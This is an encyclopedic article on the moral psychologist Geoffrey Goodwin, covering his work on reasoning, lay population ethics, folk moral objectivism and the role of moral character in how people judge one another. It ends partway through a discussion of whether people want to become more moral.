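# Geoffrey P. Goodwin: moral psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania

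## Who is Geoffrey Goodwin, and how did he come to study population ethics?

Geoffrey P. Goodwin is a professor of psychology at the University of Pennsylvania. He works in moral psychology, the empirical study of how people make moral judgments, and also studies reasoning unrelated to morality. Much of his research examines whether ordinary people take moral claims to be matters of fact, how much they weigh honesty or fairness when judging another person, and whose life they would save first. More recently, he has co-authored a paper on human extinction and another on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist.

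Finding that most people hold a moral belief does not show that the belief is right. If nine respondents in ten would give the last dose of a drug to a child rather than an adult, a hospital deciding whether it should do the same would still need an argument, because all ten could be wrong, as whole societies were when they accepted slavery. In the paper *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), Goodwin and his co-authors call their investigation "purely descriptive" and advise caution about drawing conclusions on what is right directly from lay people's answers. They do see an indirect use for such research. Philosophers often rely on their own intuitions when they argue about populations, and if psychologists can trace an intuition to an unreliable or biased way of thinking, that is some reason to trust it less. A survey alone cannot complete this "debunking"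 argument, because it cannot show that the way of thinking is unreliable on the question at hand.

### Training, and the work on reasoning

Goodwin earned his first degree at the University of Queensland, with a double major in psychology and philosophy, according to an older event biography, *Geoffrey Goodwin*. He completed a PhD in cognitive psychology at Princeton in 2006, where his mentor was Philip Johnson-Laird, a psychologist known for the theory of mental models. According to *Geoffrey P. Goodwin, Ph.D*, an entry in Neurotree, an online family tree of academics, his doctoral work examined how individuals learn simple Boolean systems (ones whose parts are either on or off) and diagnose their faults.

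The theory of mental models holds that people reason by envisaging the possibilities that fit what they have seen or heard. Around 1980, as Johnson-Laird (2010) recalls in *Mental models and human reasoning*, psychologists believed that people reason by applying formal rules, much as a logician does. In *Reasoning about relations* (2005), Goodwin and Johnson-Laird applied the theory of mental models to relations such as "left of" or "earlier than".

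If a cup is to the left of a plate, and the plate is to the left of a jug, where is the cup in relation to the jug? Someone who reasoned by formal rules would need a rule for the relation (if A is left of B, and B is left of C, then A is left of C) and would have to apply it to the two premises. Someone who reasons with a model pictures the cup, plate and jug in a row and sees that the cup is to the left of the jug. They don't need the rule, even though neither premise mentioned the cup and the jug together. In the terms of the 2005 paper, whose abstract is on PhilArchive, the model is as "iconic" as possible, meaning that its layout matches that of the things it stands for. The logical consequences emerge from this layout.

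If the second premise is changed so that the cup is to the left of both the plate and the jug, two rows fit the premises (cup, plate, jug and cup, jug, plate), so the plate could be on either side of the jug. But Goodwin and Johnson-Laird hold that people tend to construct only a single, typical model. A person who pictures only the first row will wrongly conclude that the plate must be to the left of the jug. The theory is attractive because it uses one process to explain both why people solve the original problem easily and why they make this error.

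After his doctorate, Goodwin stayed at Princeton for two years as a postdoctoral fellow with John Darley, a social psychologist best known for experiments on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. In 2008, he and Darley published Goodwin's first study of whether people regard ethical claims as objective. That July, Khemlani (2008), in *Assistant Professor Geoff Goodwin*, announced that Goodwin would join Penn's psychology department. Older biographies, including Just Security's *Geoffrey Goodwin*, call him an associate professor, as does a list of researchers on Maier's page *Attitudes towards Existential Risk*, last updated in October 2022. The University of Pennsylvania's page *Geoffrey Goodwin* now lists him as professor.

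Goodwin continued to study reasoning after he took up morality. His publication list on a University of Pennsylvania site includes a 2018 paper with Johnson-Laird on the truth of "if" statements. It also includes papers on punishment, retribution against animals, and how moral character affects impressions of other people. On his website, Goodwin says he aims to understand the psychological processes behind both moral judgments and reasoning.

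### Which lives, and which generations

Two projects of the 2010s brought him close to population ethics before he worked on it directly. One concerned how people value human lives. People readily say that all human lives are equally valuable, but when not everyone can be saved, they often put the young before the old. In *Valuing different human lives* (2014), Goodwin and Justin Landy, then his doctoral student, reported nine studies aimed at explaining how these two attitudes fit together.

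The first three studies separated negative rights, such as the right not to be killed, from positive rights, such as the right to be rescued. Respondents treated people of all ages more equally, though not fully equally, on negative rights. On positive rights, age had a large and systematic effect on whom respondents would save and whose death they found more tragic. A person can therefore believe that killing a man of 80 is about as wrong as killing a girl of 10, and still choose to rescue the girl if only one of them can be saved.

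Nobody had previously reported that people prefer to save some children over others. Omnia, a Penn magazine, illustrated the preference with a case in which a doctor has one dose of an antiviral drug and three acutely ill patients: an infant, a 10-year-old and a 35-year-old. Most people would save the 10-year-old. Landy put the "sweet spot" at ages nine to 12. This is hard to reconcile with the idea, which Landy described as the accepted one in bioethics, that people choose so as to save the most years of life. If all three patients could expect to reach 80, the infant would gain 80 years and the 10-year-old 70, so someone who was only counting years would pick the infant.

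To find out what respondents were weighing instead, Goodwin and Landy first had participants think aloud as they decided. Three considerations seemed to drive the preference for older children: others had invested more in their lives, they had better developed social relations, and they understood death better. People's spoken reasons can be rationalisations, but Studies 5a to 5c tested the three factors separately, and each affected how much respondents valued a life. The last two studies used mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of a difference runs through an intermediate factor, and pointed to social relations as the main explanation. That ranking is less certain than the finding that all three factors matter, because mediation analysis depends on assumptions about what causes what.

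Goodwin and Landy also published a meta-analysis in 2015 that statistically pooled earlier experiments to test whether incidental disgust amplifies moral judgment, for instance whether someone disgusted by a foul smell will condemn an unrelated act more harshly. The question bears on how far moral judgments come from feeling rather than reasoning. Simone Schnall and colleagues responded to the paper, and Landy and Goodwin replied in "Our Conclusions Were Tentative, But Appropriate".

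The other project was about people who do not exist yet. In *Reflecting on Sacrifices Made by Past Generations Increases a Sense of Obligation*, Watkins and Goodwin (2020) started from climate change, where people have to give something up now to benefit those who come later. Hanne Watkins had been a postdoctoral researcher in Goodwin's lab. They proposed that people who think about what their predecessors gave up for them may feel that they owe something to their successors.

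In the first experiment described in *Thinking about past generations could help us tackle climate change* (BPS Research Digest, 2019), 200 participants did a short writing task. Some wrote about the sacrifices of past generations that had mattered most to their present way of life, and the others wrote about their fashion choices. All then rated their gratitude to past generations on a scale from one to seven, their sense of obligation to future generations, and the importance of twelve social and political issues, including pollution and global warming. Those who had written about sacrifice felt more grateful and more obligated, but they did not rate the environmental issues as more important.

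A second experiment added a group who wrote about sacrifices that past generations had failed to make, and asked participants whether they would give money or pay more tax to help with environmental problems. Reflecting on sacrifice again raised gratitude but had no significant effect on willingness to pay. In the last experiment, the researchers supplied the examples of sacrifice, all from the Second World War. Gratitude rose again, but this time the sense of obligation did not rise significantly. Participants also described their own generation as more unworthy and as having an easier life.

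Watkins and Goodwin conclude that reflecting on past sacrifices strengthens people's sense of obligation by making them more grateful. The wartime experiment fits this account poorly, because gratitude rose without a clear rise in obligation. But one non-significant result does not refute the account, and feelings of unworthiness may have interfered. Watkins and Goodwin also report that a stronger sense of obligation did little for pro-environmental attitudes or motivation, so such reflection is unlikely to raise support for climate policy much.

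Neither project was population ethics in the strict sense. The patients in the rationing dilemmas are all alive, and the climate studies are about what people feel they owe future generations, whose existence is taken for granted. Population ethics also covers whether it is better that those generations exist at all, and how many people there should be. But there is a documented link. Caviola and colleagues observe that moral psychologists have mostly studied judgments about acts, such as whether it is wrong to push one man off a footbridge to save five, and have paid little attention to judgments about which state of the world is better, whoever brings it about. The one exception they name is Goodwin and Landy's paper, which is about judgments of whose death is more tragic.

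### How the collaboration came about

Lucius Caviola, the lead author on the population paper, is a psychologist who completed a doctorate at Oxford in 2019 on how people value animals. That year he also published a study of moral judgments about human extinction with Stefan Schubert and Nadira Faber. Before the population paper, he and Andreas Mogensen, another of its four authors, wrote a paper with Schubert on whether one should rescue the person who is more useful to others. Goodwin's publication list has no earlier paper with any of the other three.

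When the population paper came out, Caviola was in the psychology department at Harvard. Mogensen, a philosopher, worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which brought philosophers, economists and psychologists together to study how to do the most good. David Althaus was at the Center on Long-Term Risk in London, a research group that works to prevent suffering on a very large scale in the future. The center helped pay for the research, as did Effective Altruism Funds, a grant-maker in the movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible.

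According to the paper's credit statement, Caviola conceived the project and wrote the first draft of the manuscript. He and Althaus collected and analysed the data, and all four authors planned the studies, interpreted the data and wrote the manuscript. In the acknowledgements, the four thank the philosopher William MacAskill, Joshua Lewis and the attendees of a Global Priorities Research Workshop, among others. Neither the credit statement nor the acknowledgements include details of who approached whom. Goodwin had already published on the value of lives and on future generations, which would make him a natural choice, but that doesn't show how he came to join.

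A preprint of *Population ethical intuitions* by Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, dated 1 April 2021, covered 4,374 participants. The journal *Cognition* received the manuscript nine days later, accepted it on 11 October and published it online on 5 November 2021, in a volume dated 2022. By then the authors had evidently added data, bringing the total to 5,776 participants in nine experiments. GPI later issued the paper as its Working Paper No. 3-2024, with a note that *Cognition* had published it.

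The extinction paper, by contrast, came out first as a working paper. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) appeared as GPI Working Paper No. 1-2024 and examined how bad, how likely and how important people think human extinction is. Caviola had moved to GPI by this time. Matthew Coleman, who shared first authorship with him, was at Northeastern University, where he had been a doctoral candidate in 2022. He later became director of Giving Multiplier and an experimental psychologist at Harvard, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Matthew Coleman*. Lewis, who was thanked in the population paper, was now a co-author. He worked at New York University, where he had been an assistant professor of marketing in 2022. A later preprint is titled *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. The same four researchers also presented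 an undated conference poster, *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, on whether people want humanity to last for reasons beyond the welfare of the people who would live.

Goodwin co-wrote two papers with researchers at the Global Priorities Institute but was not one of them. The institute marks its staff and research affiliates in its list of publications, and he is marked as neither. Its working-paper series was open to outside scholars, and both papers give his affiliation as the University of Pennsylvania. The institute was founded in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025.

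## Do people think moral claims are matters of fact?

In *The psychology of meta-ethics* (2008), Goodwin and Darley asked whether people treat a claim such as "robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is wrong" more like a fact or a matter of taste. This is a question in folk metaethics, the study of what ordinary people believe about the status of moral claims.

Many philosophers had assumed that ordinary people accept moral objectivism, the view that a moral claim is true or false whatever anyone thinks of it. Some build on this assumption, arguing that if morality seems objective to people, that is some reason to believe that it is objective. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, call this the "presumptive argument" and point out that its defenders had offered no solid evidence about what people think.

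### Scoring a disagreement

Goodwin and Darley used a test from philosophy to find out whether people were objectivists, because respondents could interpret a direct question in too many ways. Under this test, someone counts as treating a matter as objective if they think that at least one party to a disagreement about it must be mistaken.

In the first experiment, 50 Princeton undergraduates read 26 statements, each about fact (Boston is further north than Los Angeles), ethics (such as the one about the bank robbery), social convention (wearing pajamas and a bath robe to a seminar is wrong), or taste (Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton). The students rated how much they agreed with each statement, from one to six, and marked it as true, false, or an opinion or attitude.

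The experimenter then picked five statements on which the student held a strong view, two ethical and one of each of the other kinds, and said that an earlier participant sharply disagreed. The student could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither of them was mistaken, or that the student could be mistaken, or could write in another answer. Hardly anyone chose the third option.

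Suppose a student is sure that the robbery is wrong. If she marks the statement as true and says that the other person is surely mistaken, she scores three, the most objective score. If she marks it as an opinion and says that perhaps neither of them is mistaken, she scores one. Either mixed answer scores two. She might mark the statement as true but say that neither of them need be mistaken, which fits a view on which each person has their own moral truth. Or she might mark it as an opinion but say that the other person is surely mistaken, which is harder to make sense of, and Goodwin and Darley allowed that it might reflect confusion.

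Students might also have used the choice between truth and opinion to show how confident they were. The second experiment therefore replaced it with a plainer question: can there be a correct answer as to whether this statement is true? This time the participants were 71 Princeton undergraduates and five students from a theological seminary. The odd combination had been the commoner of the two mixed answers about ethics, and with the new question it became the rarer. The mean scores were similar:

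| Kind of statement | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | 2.91 | 2.70 |
| Ethics | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Social convention | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Taste | 1.34 | 1.43 |

In the second experiment, the gap between facts and ethics was not statistically significant, but most students were given human evolution as their factual statement, which is more contested than the position of Boston. Students also did not simply call a statement true because they felt strongly about it. In the first experiment, they agreed very strongly that Bill Clinton was a better public speaker than George W. Bush (5.5 out of 6), but only 12% marked the statement as true.

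The finding that people treat ethics almost like fact applies to acts that hardly anyone defends, because the ethics scores come almost entirely from such acts. The experimenter looked for strong views, so nearly every student in the second experiment faced disagreement about the same two acts, the bank robbery and cheating on a lifeguard exam. Nobody in either experiment had to respond to a disagreement about abortion.

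### Which moral claims, and on what grounds

However, the students had judged all the ethical statements in the first stage, and their answers varied greatly from one statement to another. In the second experiment, 83% said that there could be a correct answer about the robbery and 79% about racial discrimination, but only 22% about early abortion and 17% about helping a terminally ill friend to die. Only nine of the 76 students gave the same answer for all eight ethical statements. On this evidence, most people are objectivists about some moral issues but not others.

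Goodwin and Darley compared this with research on reasoning, where people are also swayed by a problem's subject as well as its logical form. Drawing on the theory of mental models, they suggested that people picture the particular case (a robbery, a dying friend) and judge it on its own, without checking whether their answers are consistent. They did not test this explanation.

Goodwin and Darley also asked participants which of four grounds supported their moral beliefs, letting them tick any that applied: that a supreme being ordained the beliefs, that every good person on earth holds them, that a society could not survive without them, and that their truth is self-evident. People who ticked either of the first two had higher objectivity scores in both experiments. The third ground was also linked to higher scores, though less consistently. That link surprised Goodwin and Darley, since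 a belief can be useful to society without being true. Ticking self-evidence made no difference. In the second experiment, people who ticked none of the first three grounds averaged 1.83, and people who ticked all three averaged 2.94.

Religion had the most consistent link to objectivism. Across the first two experiments, 12 people based their morality on a divine being and would not affirm that right and wrong could exist without God. They averaged 2.95 for objectivism, against 2.43 for the 84 who cited no divine being. That group of 12 is small, but a third experiment, a web survey of 247 Princeton students, also found a link. Basing one's morality on God predicted objectivism about a false alibi and about abortion, and more weakly about a gift to charity. Political attitudes did not predict objectivism. These findings are correlational, and Goodwin and Darley say they cannot tell whether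 people's grounds for morality produce their objectivism.

Strength of feeling cannot fully explain the differences between issues either. Students agreed slightly more strongly that giving anonymously to charity is good than that robbing the bank is bad, yet only 51% thought there could be a correct answer about the giving. In *Why are some moral beliefs perceived to be more objective than others?*, Goodwin and Darley (2012) followed up on this contrast and found that people generally regard beliefs about bad acts as more objective than beliefs about good ones.

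Goodwin and Darley also found that the more people think others share a moral belief, the more objective they take it to be. *Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025) reports that this link held after Goodwin and Darley controlled for strength of agreement, which could have produced the link by itself because people agree more strongly with popular beliefs. When Goodwin and Darley manipulated perceived consensus, higher consensus led to more objectivist answers.

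This is puzzling, because agreement doesn't make a matter of taste a matter of fact. Almost everyone likes chocolate, but few would conclude that its tastiness is objective. People may treat widespread agreement as evidence that a question has a correct answer. It is also possible that the questions meant to measure objectivism were measuring something else.

### Are respondents answering the question?

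One of the original ethical statements was that opening gunfire on a crowded city street is morally bad. When told that somebody disagreed, one participant wrote that the other person might have been thinking of police officers trying to catch a criminal. A thorough objectivist could reason this way and say that neither person is mistaken, because they have different shootings in mind.

To guard against this, Goodwin and Darley told participants not to add assumptions, asked them to explain each disagreement, excluded seven of 102 responses in the first experiment and replaced the gunfire statement with the robbery. In *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, Bush and Moss (2020) reviewed 100 of those explanations and judged that only 41% clearly attributed the disagreement to a difference in moral attitudes, as Goodwin and Darley intended. Another 44% attributed it to something else, and 15% were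 unclear.

The 44% figure comes from one coder and depends on how charitably one reads short, handwritten remarks. Even if it is right, it does not show that Goodwin and Darley overstated objectivism, because respondents who imagine different circumstances are more likely to say that both parties can be right, which lowers the objectivism score.

Uncertainty can have the same effect. Bush and Moss cite a survey by the philosopher James Beebe in which 45% of Americans said that two people who disagreed about whether Julius Caesar drank wine on his 21st birthday could both be correct. Only 8% said the same about a disagreement over whether New York is further north than Los Angeles. Many of the 45% probably meant that either person might be right, since nobody knows, rather than that the truth is relative. The same interpretation could explain why controversial moral issues look less objective,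 and why consensus matters. It is less of a problem for the 2008 disagreement scores, because those students responded only about issues they felt strongly about.

Other errors inflate the score. Participants may choose "the other person is surely mistaken" merely to condemn bank robbery. A cultural relativist, who thinks that right and wrong depend on the norms of one's society, would also call a fellow American mistaken for approving of it, since American norms forbid it. Goodwin and Darley's scale does not distinguish this relativist from an objectivist.

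Pölzler and Wright designed a survey to separate them. They first explained the difference between making a moral judgment and a claim about the nature of morality, then tested whether participants had understood it. The answer options included the views that moral truth is objective, that it depends on God's commands, cultural norms or individual belief, that all moral claims are false, and that moral claims only express feelings. Participants who said that only one of two people in a dispute was right then considered the same dispute between members of different cultures. Of 172 people recruited, 117 passed the quality checks. Their answers were non-objectivist 77% of the time on questions about morality in general and nearly 90% of the time on particular issues.

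This is the strongest evidence against the idea that people are mostly objectivists, but the design has a bias of its own. Most questions offered four non-objectivist options and two objectivist ones, as Pölzler and Wright acknowledge. On the question that set out the theories in full, 68% of answers were non-objectivist, about what random picking would produce. Participants were not simply guessing, though, since their answers were not spread evenly over the options. The instructions also told people to set their own moral views aside, which may have made moral claims seem less like facts than they do in an actual argument. On the first attempt, only 35% of the student participants correctly sorted every example sentence as either a moral judgment or a claim about morality.

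In *Moral progress, knowledge and error*, Pölzler, Zijlstra and Dijkstra (2022) asked 409 online participants whether people can discover moral truths and get them wrong, as an objectivist should think. Asked about morality in general, 48% said that a person could acquire knowledge by investigating the objective truth. The figure was 83% for science, but 50% for personal preferences, no lower than for morality. When asked about three particular scientific statements (on the shape of the earth, the position of Boston and the chemical formula for water), participants gave the objectivist answer only 68% of the time. Since nearly a third of answers about such plain facts were not objectivist, the survey probably misses some objectivism about morality too.

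Beebe and Sackris found in *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016) that younger participants saw ethical statements as less objective than older participants did, so studies of undergraduates may understate objectivism in the wider population.

### The case of unjust harm

Goodwin returned to the dispute in 2021 with Paulo Sousa, Aurélien Allard and Jared Piazza. Their paper, *Folk Moral Objectivism*, responded to a 2011 study by Hagop Sarkissian and others that seemed to show people are relativists even about stabbing a stranger. In that study, participants mostly thought that if two Americans disagreed about such an act, one of them must be mistaken. They were less sure when one party came from an isolated Amazonian tribe, and less sure still when one was an alien whose only aim in life was to turn objects into pentagons.

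Sousa and colleagues repeated the study with 615 people and got the same pattern. They also asked what participants had assumed about the second judge. Many doubted that the alien had grasped that the victim did not want to be stabbed, and those who did were less likely to say that somebody must be mistaken. This is another case of the gunfire problem. Such doubts did not explain the whole pattern, since the tribe and the alien still made a difference after the researchers allowed for participants' assumptions.

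Sousa and colleagues then rewrote the cases to specify that the victim was innocent and stabbed against their will. When the American who condemned the act disagreed with a member of the tribe, 74% of people gave the objectivist answer that only the American was correct, close to the 82% who did so when both judges were American. People were still divided when the other judge was the alien, with 53% giving that answer. In a further study, the researchers varied whether the alien knew that humans find being stabbed painful and undesirable. When it knew, 70% gave the objectivist answer, even though the alien could feel no pain itself, compared with 48% when it did not know.

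A cultural relativist could still have given the objectivist answer in these studies, because the stabber was an American breaking American norms. The last two studies ruled this out by setting the act in a tribe that permits it. In one of them, a man kills his healthy child because he finds the child unattractive, and an outsider calls this wrong "independent of any prevailing cultural norms". Ninety-two percent of participants said the outsider was correct. When the child was dying of a contagious disease, 37% said so.

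Sousa and colleagues take the difference as support for their hypothesis that people regard a harmful act as objectively wrong if they see it as unjust. The support is weaker than it looks, because participants who think it permissible to end a dying child's suffering will reject the outsider's claim even if they believe morality is objective. The drop to 37% therefore partly reflects which acts people condemn, rather than whether they think moral claims are objective. The 92% is more informative, since those participants held to a moral claim that went against the norms of the society in question.

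The paper therefore answers the objection about misread circumstances, at least for blatant cruelty among American online participants, but it does not show that people are objectivists about morality generally. If its hypothesis is right, someone who sees abortion as an injustice to the fetus should think it objectively wrong, however controversial the issue is, but the paper did not test this. It also does not explain why only 28% of answers in Pölzler and Wright's results were objectivist even about whether men who violently punish their children are cruel.

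Moss and colleagues, including Bush and Caviola (who later collaborated with Goodwin), find the reply to Sarkissian convincing. They still hold that people's answers vary greatly between issues, and that recent studies have tended to find more relativist answers than objectivist ones. They propose that people use such answers to signal whether they will tolerate disagreement, saying "we can both be right" if they will and "one of us must be wrong" if they will not.

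In experiments by Moss and colleagues, participants saw relativists as more tolerant and empathic, and objectivists as more serious about morality. When participants were asked to answer in a way that would impress another person, their answers depended on whether that person shared their moral view. But their answers did not change when the researchers only told them that such a person would evaluate them. People seem to know how objectivism sounds to others, but it is unclear whether this affects what they say about morality when nobody has asked them to make a good impression.

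## How much does moral character count when people judge one another?

Participants in Moss and colleagues' experiments inferred what relativists and objectivists were like from how they talked. Goodwin has studied such inferences more broadly in research on person perception, the way people form impressions of one another. His main claim is that moral character, meaning traits such as honesty, fairness and loyalty, counts for more in those impressions than psychologists had thought.

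The model Goodwin challenged has two dimensions, warmth (friendliness and sociability) and competence. It goes back to 1946, when Solomon Asch found that adding "warm" or "cold" to a list of someone's traits changed what people inferred about the rest of their personality. *Moral Character* (2025), a handbook chapter, recounts that they supposed warm people were wiser and even better-looking. In 1968, Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues had participants sort 64 traits into groups likely to occur in the same person. Their groupings seemed to reflect two dimensions, one social and one intellectual.

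This model had no separate dimension for moral traits. Researchers counted some of them under warmth, but not consistently. In 2002, Susan Fiske and colleagues included tolerance and sincerity in their measure of warmth. In 2007, Fiske and two of the same colleagues used a measure that included only warmth and friendliness. So when a study found that warmth mattered, it could be unclear whether friendliness or sincerity was responsible.

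### Separating morality from warmth

Goodwin, Piazza and Rozin (2014), in *Moral character information predominates in person perception and evaluation*, let ordinary people draw the line. Participants rated 170 traits for how useful each would be in judging someone's moral character, warmth or abilities. Goodwin (2015) summarised the work in a review, *Moral Character in Person Perception*, which gives average ratings for the traits used in one of the studies, on a scale from one to nine:

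| Kind of trait | Examples | Useful for judging morality | Useful for judging warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral, less warm | honest, fair, loyal, courageous | 7.64 | 5.50 |
| Warm, less moral | sociable, funny, playful, easygoing | 5.15 | 7.32 |
| Both | kind, humble, forgiving, grateful | 7.30 | 7.47 |
| Ability | intelligent, musical, athletic, logical | 3.94 | 3.84 |

Morality and warmth are not completely separate, since even the traits in the first row scored above the midpoint of the warmth scale. But a person can have one without the other. Goodwin's example of high morality and low warmth is the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who was highly principled and notoriously severe with his students.

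Participants then rated people from their own lives, and US presidents, on such traits and gave their overall impression of each. The purely moral traits predicted these impressions better than any others, including traits like kindness that are both moral and warm. Competence mattered little, except in impressions of presidents.

"Predominates" has a statistical meaning here. People think well of some acquaintances and badly of others, and ratings of morality and of warmth can each predict part of that variation. The two parts overlap because people often see the same acquaintance as both honest and friendly. Outside that overlap, the purely moral traits explained, on average, almost eight times as much of the variation as the purely warm ones. That does not make morality eight times as important as warmth, because both may contribute to the overlap.

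The ratio may also be inflated, because the same participants gave both the trait ratings and the overall impressions. Someone who dislikes a president's policies may call him dishonest for that reason. One judgment easily influences another. In a study described by the news site PsyPost, almost all participants rated a moral politician well above an immoral one on everything, including physical attractiveness.

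Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide which traits the person being judged has. Goodwin and colleagues described people in 12 social roles, from surgeon to store cashier, and varied their moral and warm traits independently. Moral traits had more influence than warm ones in three quarters of the roles and about equal influence in the rest. The difference was larger for more important roles. No participant compared different sorts of traits for the same role, so they were probably not just giving the answer that sounded right. The size of the difference still depends partly on the words chosen, since "dishonest" may be a harsher word than "unsociable".

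For a more natural test, the researchers used 235 obituaries from the *New York Times*. Raters who did not know the hypothesis scored what each obituary conveyed about the person's morality, warmth and competence. Other adults, reading about these people for the first time, gave their overall impressions. Moral information explained more than two and a half times as much of the variation in these impressions as information about warmth did, again leaving out the variation that both explained. Moral information still explained more after the researchers adjusted for obituaries containing more about character than about warmth.

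The ratio of two and a half is probably a better guide than the ratio of eight, because different people supplied the ratings and the impressions in the obituary study. Warmth and competence also contributed independently in that study. But people don't usually form impressions of others by reading obituaries of notable strangers, and neither ratio necessarily holds for a new neighbour.

### When friendliness counts against a person

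Landy, Piazza and Goodwin (2016) proposed in *When It's Bad To Be Friendly and Smart* that morality matters so much because it indicates whether a person means well or ill, while competence indicates how capable they are of doing what they intend, and sociability how easily they can recruit allies to help. If so, friendliness and competence should be welcome in a good person but less welcome, or even unwelcome, in a bad one, since charm and cleverness help a fraudster rob more people.

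Landy and colleagues first tested whether people judge morality, competence and sociability separately. In two studies, 921 online participants rated people they knew on 18 traits. A model with two dimensions fitted the ratings poorly, and one with three fitted them much better. In the first study, morality was more closely related to competence (an average correlation of 0.53) than to sociability (0.30), which is hard to explain if morality is just a part of warmth.

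They then tested the prediction about bad people in several ways. In one test, each of 225 participants read a description of a man called Mike as moral, slightly immoral or very immoral. Their average impressions of him, on a scale from zero to 100, were 87, 39 and 10. The participants then said how their impression would change if they learned that he had other traits, such as being friendly or intelligent. Such traits would moderately improve their impression of the moral Mike and slightly improve their impression of the slightly immoral Mike. Sociable traits would worsen their impression of the very immoral Mike. Competence seemed to have the same effect, but that result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.073).

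Participants also said that learning Mike was unfriendly or incompetent would worsen their impression of him, however moral he was. So the very immoral Mike would look worse whether he turned out to be friendly or unfriendly. The theory does not predict this, since an unfriendly immoral person should have fewer allies and be less of a threat. Landy and colleagues call the result paradoxical and leave it to future research.

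A bigger difficulty is that participants were forecasting their reactions. In two other experiments, with 99 students and 640 online participants, people instead gave their impressions of someone who was, for instance, dishonest and sociable. They always thought badly of immoral people, but slightly less so if the person was friendly or competent. In the online experiment, competence raised impressions of moral people by 1.63 standard deviations and of immoral people by only 0.14. There is therefore strong evidence that these traits improve impressions of immoral people less than impressions of moral people. The evidence that they make impressions of immoral people worse comes from forecasts like those about Mike, and from a study in which 113 students said they would prefer an immoral acquaintance to be unsociable and incompetent.

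Honesty and compassion worked differently. In a last experiment, participants expected to think better of an immoral person who turned out to have a moral quality, such as a callous man who was honest. But Piazza, Goodwin and colleagues (2014) found in *When a virtue is not a virtue* that dedication worsens people's view of a terrorist's morality, while kindness improves it.

Edward Royzman, who co-wrote that paper, and Hagan later argued that the contrast is an artefact. People assume that a dedicated Nazi is dedicated to Nazism, but that a kind Nazi is kind to everyone. When Royzman and Hagan specified that the Nazi was kind to other Nazis, kindness made him look worse too. *Moral Character* responds that this difference comes from the words' meanings, because nobody can be dedicated to every cause at once, while a person can be kind to people on both sides of a conflict. This fairly explains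 why the two words affect judgements differently, but accepting it means conceding that kindness helps a bad person's reputation only if people think it extends beyond his own side.

### Does it depend on what the judge wants?

Landy and colleagues wrote in 2016 that positive moral traits "are always positive in person perception". Landy called moral character "perhaps the only kind of trait that is unambiguously positive" in *Morality*, a Chicago Booth article about the research. In 2018, the psychologists David Melnikoff and April Bailey challenged this view, arguing that people value moral traits in others only when those traits suit their current goals.

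In one of their four experiments, participants choosing a spy for their own side preferred an untrustworthy one, even though they regarded him as more immoral, as the World Economic Forum's *There's a strange paradox around liking people who are immoral* (2018) reports. In another, participants playing a prosecutor liked a merciless juror more than a merciful one. Men in committed relationships liked a faithful woman more than an unfaithful one, but the difference was smaller among other men. People who had divided a sum of money selfishly, and might be punished for it by a third party, preferred a third party who did not care about fairness.

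In *Reply to Melnikoff and Bailey*, Landy, Piazza and Goodwin answered that the juror and spy experiments measured momentary liking rather than overall impressions. When Melnikoff and Bailey asked participants which juror or spy they would rather have as a friend, most chose the merciful juror and the honest spy, and even the prosecutors leaned towards the merciful juror. Landy and colleagues added that mercy reflects warmth more than morality, and that a spy who can lie is better at the job. They accepted the money experiment as an exception, in which people doing something questionable do not want a fair-minded judge. But they expected such exceptions to be uncommon because most people see themselves as highly moral.

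The friendship answers are the best part of this reply. They suggest that a prosecutor who wants a merciless juror for the trial has not come to admire mercilessness. But friendship is a role too, and an honest friend suits almost anyone's goals, so Melnikoff and Bailey could predict the same answers. The point about people's good opinion of themselves is weaker, because people can want someone ruthless on their side while believing that their side is in the right. Participants liked the dishonest spy when he was working for the CIA against ISIS, which Landy and colleagues themselves call a noble goal.

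*Moral Character*, which presents the 2014 and 2016 studies as its writers' own work, concedes that "always" was "clearly too broad". It makes two narrower claims instead: that people value moral traits whatever other traits a person has, and that moral traits almost always improve overall impressions, by more than competence or sociability does. Both claims fit the evidence. How much they matter outside the laboratory depends on how often people form an overall impression of someone rather than judging them for a particular role, such as juror, colleague or ally.

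Other researchers broadly accept that morality carries the most weight. Bauman and Helzer call it the primary dimension on which people evaluate others. Even *The Limits of the Primacy of Morality Hypothesis*, which asks whether this holds for impressions of experts, describes the supporting evidence as ample. Researchers have been slower to separate morality from warmth. *Multiple Reputations*, for example, groups the two together, contrasts them with competence, and suggests that the task determines whether that combined dimension or competence matters more.

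In 2015, Goodwin also left open how people combine several moral traits into one judgment. *Forming Evaluations of Moral Character* (2024), a study with 720 participants, found that people rely most on whether someone is honest, helpful, compassionate, loyal and responsible, and seem to take a simple average of what they know about that person.

Whether it is wise to judge people by character depends partly on whether character is stable. Sceptics have long cited a 1928 study by Hartshorne and May, in which a child's honesty in one situation correlated only about 0.20 with honesty in another. *Moral Character* cites newer evidence for stability. Meindl and colleagues followed students for nine days and found that honesty, compassion and fairness in one half of the period predicted the same trait in the other half, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.97. These were self-reports, so some of the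 stability may reflect how students see themselves. But another team coded recorded snippets of speech and also found consistent differences between people in moral behaviours such as empathy and blame.

### Do people want to be more moral themselves?

One might expect people who care so much about morality in others to want to be more moral themselves. Many people do want to change their personalities. Reynolds (2020), writing for the British Psychological Society, cites a study in which 78% of people wanted to improve on at least one of five broad traits, such as extraversion or conscientiousness.

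For *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020), Jessie Sun, then at the University of California, Davis, and Goodwin had 800 people rate themselves on traits ranging from "being a fair person" to "being full of energy" and say how much they wanted to change each one. Another 958 people, who each knew a participant well, rated that participant on the same traits and said how much they wanted the participant to change. According to the blog post *I'm Morally Good Enough Already, Thanks!* (2019), the 800 were psychology undergraduates, who nominated the acquaintances themselves.

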